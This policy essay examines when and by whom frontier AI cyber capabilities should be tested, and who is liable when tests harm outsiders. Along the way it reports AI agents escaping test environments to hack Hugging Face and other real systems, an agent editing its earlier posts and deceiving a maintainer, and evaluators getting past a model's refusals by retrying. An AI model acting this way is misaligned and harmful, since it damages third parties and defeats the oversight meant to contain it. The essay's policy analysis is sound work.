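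A legal duty triggered during training would have applied earliest. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent needed online files for a spreadsheet task and tried to reach the internet by attacking Artifactory. A law could have required containment and monitoring from the start of that run, with evaluations at intervals as the model improved, but it could not have required a cyber evaluation before the run began because there was no finished model to test.

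| Duty begins at | OpenAI's internal research models | Claude Opus 4.6 | What the law could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Not covered | Covered, but the harm came during testing | A full evaluation |
| Internal use | Probably covered by July, too late for the events of May | Depends on who was using it in January | A first evaluation |
| Training | Covered from May | Covered | Containment, monitoring and tests at intervals |

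OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause development. The requirement's weakness is that somebody first has to find that the model is Critical, and the tests that could show this are dangerous.

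OpenAI's newer rule starts sooner. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that automated monitors must now cover all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended this to every use of Astra with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. This is substantial, but a law could require monitoring only for models near the frontier.

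Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. The company is free to do so, which is a good reason to put at least the basic trigger in law.

Some proposals would cover internal models through regular reports. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, defines deployment as giving a model to third parties. But it would make large developers send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The largest would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how they manage those risks and report at least every six months.

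These reports could easily miss a short-lived model. OpenAI began training its new research models in May and June, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the one behind most of the attack. That model's entire period of training and use could have fallen between two quarterly summaries. Anthropic (2026) proposed risk reports every six months that include any "substantially riskier" models a developer deploys internally. OpenAI might not have listed its model in such a report, because the model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and the company had not yet finished measuring what it could do.

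Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, suggests having outside auditors watch internal deployments and requiring companies to keep logs for any untested model. Logging is easier to require from the first day of training. Logs wouldn't stop an attack, but they would make it less likely to go unnoticed for months.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and neglect how companies deploy and contain their models. The incidents largely support this. A legal duty should probably grow in stages, requiring containment and monitoring once a near-frontier model gets tools in training, a first evaluation before staff use it widely, and a full evaluation before release. At each stage, developers should assume that a new model is at least as capable as the previous model until a test shows otherwise.

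### When to test again

A model can become more dangerous after it has passed an evaluation. Its developer may train it further, connect it to new tools or loosen its filters, sometimes without changing its name. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish its latest risk assessments when it makes a "substantial modification". This means a significant change in how the model is deployed, such as adding a feature, letting customers train the model further on their own data, or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic's proposal would require a new public report when a developer releases a materially more capable model, or a comparable one with materially weaker safeguards.

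Neither rule clearly covers a customer who builds a better scaffold, although a scaffold can greatly change what a model can do. The original developer may not know the scaffold exists. A government evaluator would do better to repeat its tests every few months with the best scaffolds available, and to order a full evaluation if a model's score rose sharply.

Repeating an existing test is fairly cheap, so a regulator could ask for a short retest after each major update and a full evaluation only if the results clearly change.

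### Developers below the threshold

Lawmakers usually decide which models to cover by the computing power used in training. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts any later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the law by building on an earlier model of its own. The regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it, which is a mistake if training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model might then need less computing power than the threshold. Anthropic would start at 10²⁵ operations and suggests that a threshold based on capability may make sense later.

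Both proposals also exempt small companies based on revenue and spending, but they combine the two tests differently. Under the House bill, a developer counts as large only if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A research lab that had spent $9 billion but sold almost nothing would not have to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's proposal would cover that lab, because spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research is enough even without revenue.

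Khan compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it joins the frontier. A public body could reduce this burden by running a first check itself. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so ten runs would cost less than $500. Only models that did well would need a more expensive evaluation. A small company with a weak model would then face almost no burden, but its size would not exempt it if its model were dangerous.

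### Open-weight models and the Kimi K3 assessment

The timing of a test matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw the weights once they are released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them. The safeguards may do little even when left in place. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the evaluators got past the refusals by retrying a few times. An evaluation before release should therefore assume that attackers will use the model without safeguards.

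Governments came close to this with Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

The evaluators first used a version of ExploitBench that covers 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and gives credit for partial progress towards a working exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

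They then gave K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but it shows that a model anyone would soon be able to download could finish the attack.

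UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards off, so the scores don't measure what a criminal could get from the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, so for someone without special access, the practical gap between K3 and the closed models may be smaller than the scores suggest.

K3's overall cyber score is also less certain than the others. The way the model was hosted limited which tests the evaluators could run, so they based its score on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. ExploitBench covers attacks on one JavaScript engine, and a model could be unusually good or bad at those. However, K3 also placed above GLM-5.2 and well below the leaders on The Last Ones.

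In a separate study that did not include K3, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The seven-month figure comes from AISI's cyber ranges, and AISI considers it the weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also cautions that open models may not repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

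Moonshot later published K3's weights, TechInformed reported. The assessment gave defenders a warning, but neither agency had the power to make Moonshot wait.

### Whether a national law burdens only domestic firms

K3 is a good example for opponents of a mandate. An American law could delay American models by weeks while a company in Beijing published a similar model for anyone to download. Attackers would use the foreign model, and American companies would lose sales while no one became safer.

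A 30-day wait before each release would use up between a seventh and a quarter of a lead of four to seven months. These losses wouldn't add up across models if developers kept working on the next model during the test. A review that often took six months would be far more damaging.

The argument also depends on foreign attackers using foreign models. But Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 spying campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. As long as the most capable models are American, an American duty would cover the ones that attackers would most like to use. The results of the required evaluations would also show defenders what open-weight models may be able to do some months later.

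Governments can test downloadable models without the developer's help. CAISI evaluated two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, before it worked on K3. Taxpayers, rather than the foreign developer, pay for these tests, which may come too late to affect the release. Governments also can't test a model this way if a foreign government keeps it secret.

A country could also make testing a condition of selling in its market. The EU's AI Act already applies to developers based elsewhere that offer their models in the EU. For open-weight models, a law could put the duty on companies that host them for paying customers. These rules would deal with much of the unfairness to domestic firms but do little about crime. In a July post on open-weight models, Anthropic's Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, partly because "bad actors are unlikely to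 be legitimate US businesses". A testing condition that applied only to legitimate businesses would also miss most bad actors.

Countries could reduce developers' costs by recognising one another's tests. The EU and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. The K3 assessment shows that British and American evaluators can agree on a method and publish a joint result in a week. Recognition would be harder where a score can lead to legal penalties, because each government would want to know how the other had set up the test.

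Amodei wants compulsory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepts that it "would need to be global" to work, with China taking part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. That reasoning is weaker for hacking, because a pandemic could harm the country that started it, while a government that spies through computer networks benefits from models that are good at breaking into them.

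## Who should run the tests and who should check the testers

Countries can rely on one another's tests only if they trust the organisations that run them. The incidents of 2026 make that harder, because OpenAI, the contractor Irregular and the government institute AISI all ran tests that went wrong.

### Four kinds of evaluator

A developer has the best access to its own model. It can start testing during training, examine the model's internal activity and replay old runs, which is how Anthropic found that its first explanation of its incidents was wrong. But it loses sales if a result is bad, and the people who designed the training may not think of the right test. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that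 it was real.

Developers hire contractors partly to fill such gaps. Anthropic said in July that outside partners offer "environments and scenarios more diverse than we could build alone". However, a contractor may supply several developers with similar environments. One partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and Irregular's open connections also let models from OpenAI, Google and Meta reach real companies. Sharing a contractor makes results easier to compare, but a single fault can affect every customer. A regulator might also hesitate to suspend a contractor if that would interrupt testing at four companies.

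Non-profits have fewer commercial ties. METR is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from frontier developers' employees, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses. Its access to models before release can be limited. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 through ordinary API access on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Those tasks did not focus on hacking, so the tests could not replace a cyber evaluation.

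A non-profit evaluator must also protect confidential information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model discuss it, using a codename. Even so, METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of METR's API keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive.

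Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. The comparison is fair, but few people can do this work and many of them know each other. A regulator could bar individuals with close ties from a particular review without barring their whole organisation.

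A government body has no sales to protect and can handle classified material. It can also take on slow work, such as the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy. But AISI still needs developers' consent, and politicians can interfere, as when US officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

| Evaluator | Access | Skill | Independence | Secrecy | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
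| Developer | Fullest, from training onwards | Knows its own model best | Marks its own work | Decides most of what to publish | Serious incidents, some with detailed public accounts |
| Paid contractor | Set by the customer, often for a few days | Varied hacking tests | Depends on developers for income | Bound by contract | Irregular's faults affected several developers |
| Non-profit, such as METR | Set by agreement | Strong on how agents behave | No company funding, but free credits and social ties | Companies can redact its reports | Critical reviews; a stolen API key |
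| Government body, such as AISI | Voluntary, often with filters off | Builds its own cyber ranges | No sales at stake, but open to political pressure | Can use classified material | Zero Energy; the July incident |

A law could divide the work among three parties. Developers would test from training onwards, because nobody else is present during training to do it. An evaluator that the developer did not choose would repeat the most important tests before release, and a separate body would investigate accidents.

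### The NSA director's two roles

Executive Order 14409 separates these jobs much less. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the standard is wrong, no outside expert could tell. If the threshold were too high, the government would miss dangerous models, and the public would see only that it had labelled very few models as covered.

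The criticism is a little too strong, because officials from the Treasury and CISA help write the test, and the director must consult several other officials before labelling a model. But none of them has to repeat the test, so they might not catch a mistake.

The NSA has another conflict of interest, because it spies on foreign networks and can benefit from flaws that software makers haven't fixed. Irregular tells software makers about the previously unknown flaws that GPT-6 Astra found. If the NSA found similar flaws while testing a model, the government could decide to keep some of them secret under its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which weighs the case for disclosing a flaw against the flaw's value for intelligence.

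The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres under long-term government contracts. The federation names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services.

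This remedy protects the assessors from companies better than it protects them from the government. The Defense Department sponsors these centres, and the NSA, which is part of the department, directly sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre that found fault with the benchmark would therefore be criticising its own sponsor or another part of the Defense Department. At least one assessor should come from elsewhere, perhaps one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which also have secure facilities.

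The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money but calls this manageable, because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure buildings. That is plausible if they repeat an existing test, since two tests as short as AISI's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra would fit easily within the order's 30 days. FedRAMP is a less encouraging precedent because its approvals have often taken many months. An assessor could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark whenever it changes and repeating the test only when a model scores close to the threshold or its developer objects.

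The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This would add no time to a model's review. A hospital network could see whether it qualified for early access, and officials would find it harder to favour companies they liked.

### What classification protects

A realistic cyber evaluation can contain working attacks on software that people still use, so publishing it could help criminals. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data and stops developers from tuning a model to pass. Published details can affect how models behave during a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the ExploitGym paper, and they attacked in large part because they were mistaken about the scoring.

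Outsiders can't correct a classified test, and tests often need correcting. Many of ExploitGym's tasks may be impossible, and Zero Energy had a configuration error. The public knows about these faults because people outside the classified system studied or described the tests. A classified benchmark could have similar faults for years. A developer might not learn its own score, since the order lets agencies decide how much to share.

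Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which has no settled measurements. Hacking ability is easier to measure, because a captured flag is fairly hard to dispute. But whether a score justifies restricting a model is still a matter of judgment, and classification hides the reasoning behind it.

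The government could keep current tasks classified and release old ones once software makers have fixed the flaws they involve, much as exam boards publish papers after the exam. From the start, it could publish the number of runs, the token budget and the general skills tested. Reviewers with security clearance who don't answer to the NSA could see everything, and each developer could see enough of its own result to challenge it.

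### Outside reviews of the incidents

OpenAI chose who would review the Hugging Face attack. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's main findings, while METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. OpenAI first planned for three assessors, two from METR and one from Redwood, to spend two days at its offices. It then invited them back twice in August, once for further experiments and once to study a fuller set of transcripts. They spent six days there in total.

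The agreement limited METR to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own investigation. The researchers also couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. This access fell well short of what METR considers necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

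OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. A private version included more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in public, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some quantities. METR took no fee, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. It admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it is also good evidence that investigators need a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

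Anthropic's agreement with METR looks broader. It gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Preparing for the review was already useful, because Anthropic discovered the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic has also published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack, so other researchers can check the company's account of that run.

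If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement in September, they ended in November. On 5 December, METR's front page still had no report on the Claude incidents. The work may have taken longer, which the agreement allows.

METR has since published other reviews of Anthropic, and the terms of such reviews have changed quickly. METR had needed OpenAI's approval to publish a review of OpenAI's safety experiments on an open-weight model (METR, 2025). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the six-person team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require the team to remove some sensitive details (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

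| METR's review | What METR saw | Developer's control | What the developer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts; six days on site | Could redact non-public information | Most raw reasoning extracts and some quantities |
| Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The company's internal report | Could veto or redact the review | Nothing |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Extensive internal evidence | Could redact, but METR could disclose that it had | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

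The number of redactions in a review is a poor measure of the reviewer's independence. The METR review with no redactions, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was the one for which METR had seen the least. METR worked only from the Risk Report, under older terms that let Anthropic block publication, but still criticised the report severely.

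It matters more whether an evaluator can tell readers that something important is missing. METR could do this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that might speed up its competitors. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR found ambiguous. In a review of a hacking incident, a government body with security clearance could check the withheld parts.

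METR also planned to review AISI's July incident, but in early December its front page had no report on this incident either. AISI is one of METR's funders. METR promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove, but disclosure wouldn't make the review independent. Parliament could choose a second reviewer that receives no money from AISI.

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the limits on METR's work at OpenAI to an aircraft manufacturer restricting a crash investigation. Fortune (2026) concluded that a regulator should be able to investigate AI incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a good model. It can subpoena records and takes technical help from manufacturers, but it decides what to investigate, and it doesn't write the aviation rules whose failures it may uncover. An AI equivalent would need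 to set a minimum severity for the incidents it investigates. METR has already documented 44 cases of agents defying their users, escaping test environments or faking results, and a small agency couldn't investigate them all.

### CAISI's money and legal footing

CAISI would be an obvious choice for some of this work, but as of June 2026 no statute established it. The Biden administration had created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and changed its priorities. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and could protect its freedom to publish.

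Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to vote separately to fund it. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. That limit could be as serious as the shortage of money, because building a cyber range takes skilled people several months.

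METR's computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation would have used up 4% of CAISI's budget. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If Congress required CAISI to test every frontier model without giving it a much larger budget, the centre would probably have to rely on the developers' own results or hire contractors.

### Licensing and paying evaluators

Private money is arriving faster than public money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, at least 20 times CAISI's 2026 budget. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the work, including attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for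 what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise, own no shares in the company they assess, and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet these conditions and still have a conflict of interest. Accenture sells services that help businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which knows how a badly run test can harm outsiders. But Hugging Face hosts open-weight models that compete with Claude, so it might benefit from a harsh result.

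A licensing body could test evaluators' skill by giving every applicant the same model and cyber range and comparing their scores. An applicant that measured a 20% success rate where others measured 60% would probably be using a poor scaffold. The body could also plant a fault, such as an open internet connection, and see whether the applicant found it before starting the model. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's new access that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

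A licensed evaluator still has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it and it wants repeat business. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Auditors hired by the factories they inspected routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. The auditors became more truthful and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much the change in payment mattered by itself.

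A government could copy the arrangement by charging frontier developers a levy in proportion to their revenue to pay licensed evaluators. The regulator would assign the evaluator at random, and a developer could object only to a conflict of interest or a security risk. This works less well while there are few qualified firms, because a random choice between two gives little protection. The regulator could begin with temporary licences for specific kinds of test, so that new evaluators could enter without immediately being trusted with an unreleased model whose filters are off.

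Public evaluators should need a licence too. Before AISI's July test, an outside inspector might have questioned the decision to allow open internet access.

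## Who is liable when a test harms an outsider

A licence would not settle who pays when an evaluator's test goes wrong. In an invented case that resembles several real ones, a developer hires a contractor to run a hacking test with the model's filters off. The contractor leaves an internet connection open but tells the model there isn't one. The model breaks into a small online shop whose address matches that of the exercise's fictional target, copies customer records and deletes some orders. The shop spends $80,000 on investigators and repairs, and loses $150,000 in sales.

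The shop's position is uncertain under American and British law. By early October 2026, the real incidents had led to at least one lawsuit, but no reported criminal charges or settlements.

### Criminal charges

American prosecutors would start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, which punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department policy that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The contractor's staff thought the test was sealed, so they didn't intend to access anyone's computer, and neither did the developer's staff. A court can't convict the model, even though it did in some sense intend the access.

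Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on Hugging Face, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but an employee would have acted with human intent, which is missing from the real case. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as it stands.

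Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, are more optimistic about a prosecution. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point to a part of the CFAA that covers people who recklessly cause damage. They argue that a company might be reckless if it switched off a model's safeguards and left it a route to outside networks. However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional.

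The two cited precedents don't solve this problem because both defendants meant to reach other people's systems, while the contractor in the example did not choose to connect to the shop. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread further than he expected, but he had designed it to enter other people's computers. Owners sued Porsche over a remote update that damaged their cars' systems, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose.

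A prosecutor could also try to show wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts that would prove a crime. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that wilful blindness can count as knowledge. A contractor that forgot to check the connection would not be wilfully blind, but one that strongly suspected the connection was open and told its staff not to check might be.

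After a year of accidents, it is harder for a company to claim it didn't know a test could harm outsiders. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose model did this could say it didn't know. But a company can know that models sometimes escape without knowing that the one it is testing will. OpenAI is at more legal risk than most because it restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its network. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that a criminal case would succeed, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), but he was speaking before OpenAI published its account of the warnings it had missed.

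British law has much the same gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the offender must intend to get access and know that it is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. Section 3 already covers reckless damage, but only by someone who knows that their act is unauthorised.

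Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close the American gap with their AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the act would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, and a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

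These legal tests would give an odd result in the example. The contractor, as the operator, might escape liability because it thought the test was sealed. The developer would find it very hard to deny knowing that the model could hack, since it was paying for a hacking test. Its liability would depend on whether it was reasonable to switch off the filters and trust the contractor. "Should have known" is also a low bar for a crime when executives could go to prison, as Murphy suggested. A higher bar, such as ignoring a known fault in the containment, would still cover the worst conduct without threatening staff with prison for an ordinary mistake.

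### What the shop could claim

The CFAA also lets victims sue. They need less proof than a prosecutor does, but they still have to show that someone broke the Act, so the lack of intent remains a problem. The Act rules out civil claims for negligently designed software, which blocks the obvious argument against the developer. Its definition of loss would otherwise help the shop, because it covers both the cost of repairs and sales lost while a service is down.

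Alston & Bird note that a court has already applied the CFAA to an AI agent in a civil case. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. The order was on hold in July during an appeal. Perplexity had allegedly continued after Amazon told it to stop, which makes intent much easier to show than after a misconfigured test.

Negligence fits the example better because it doesn't require intent. The shop would have to prove that the contractor owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

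Breach is probably the easiest to prove. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has left a connection open, and a 10% chance that an open connection leads to a break-in like the shop's. The expected harm is

0.05 × 0.10 × $230,000 = $1,150.

If checking the connection takes $100 of staff time, skipping the check is careless. It would be harder to prove carelessness if a model had escaped, as OpenAI's agents did, through a flaw that nobody knew about.

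The shop needs the contractor's and developer's records to prove causation, and it may not even know about the break-in. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the organisations in Anthropic's July report had not detected the intrusions on their own. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that even the Hugging Face attack may not have met the definition of a reportable incident in California's, New York's or Illinois's AI laws. An agent can also tamper with the evidence, as AISI's agent did when it edited its earlier posts.

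The shop would not have to explain why the model behaved as it did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without studying the car's data. Similarly, a log showing an attack from the contractor's network might be enough for a court to infer fault.

The type of loss is the most likely reason for the shop's claim to fail. American and English courts usually refuse to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak drove away their customers, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. The shop could argue that deleting its orders damaged its property, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. It might recover the cost of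 restoring the orders but nothing for the lost sales.

Under product liability, the shop may not have to prove carelessness, but it would have to show that a defective product harmed it. A model that the developer is still testing and has not sold may not count as a product. The EU's new rules, which apply from 9 December, won't help the shop because they compensate only individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market.

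Two bills in Congress could make such claims easier. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Its text, on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* page, covers harm to businesses as well as consumers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help outsiders sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Either bill would help the shop only if that bill covered models in testing.

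Breach of contract is simpler to prove but helps few victims. Lowenstein Sandler considers it perhaps the most immediate legal claim arising from AISI's test, because GitHub confirmed that the agent had broken its terms. But that claim belongs to GitHub, and the maintainer the agent tried to deceive has no contract with AISI. The shop in the example likewise has no contract with the contractor or developer.

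### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, in the first known lawsuit over the incidents. OpenAI's agents had not attacked LASST itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing its agents to access them, without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

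LASST relies on a California law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The missed warnings in June and July support this, but they show that OpenAI knew agents were breaking into its own systems, which is not quite the same as knowing they would break into someone else's.

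LASST must also show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public on the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives LASST's argument some support. But the law on autonomous AI applies where the AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and a court may doubt that extra briefings count as harm to LASST.

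LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. It isn't seeking damages, so a win would not compensate Hugging Face. The order might do little to prevent another accident, because OpenAI could again say it didn't know about the access. An order to verify containment before each test would be more useful.

Hugging Face itself had not sued by early October. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for this. Companies in the industry often depend on one another, so the victims best able to pay for a lawsuit may be the least willing to bring one.

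State officials have more freedom to act. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported in August that 15 Republican attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep evidence about the attack. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and on 28 September it asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

### Dividing the bill

In the example, the contractor made the mistake, but the developer supplied a dangerous model with its filters off and could have checked the connection. A court could hold both responsible. Suppose it assigns 70% of the fault to the contractor and 30% to the developer, and the contractor goes bankrupt. In places where each defendant owes the whole amount, the shop could collect all $230,000 from the developer. Where each owes only its own share, the shop would get $69,000 from the developer.

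The developer might reply that a company isn't usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. But there are exceptions for especially dangerous work, and hacking tests with the filters off may well qualify. The developer may also have been careless itself, as Anthropic arguably was when it didn't verify Irregular's set-up.

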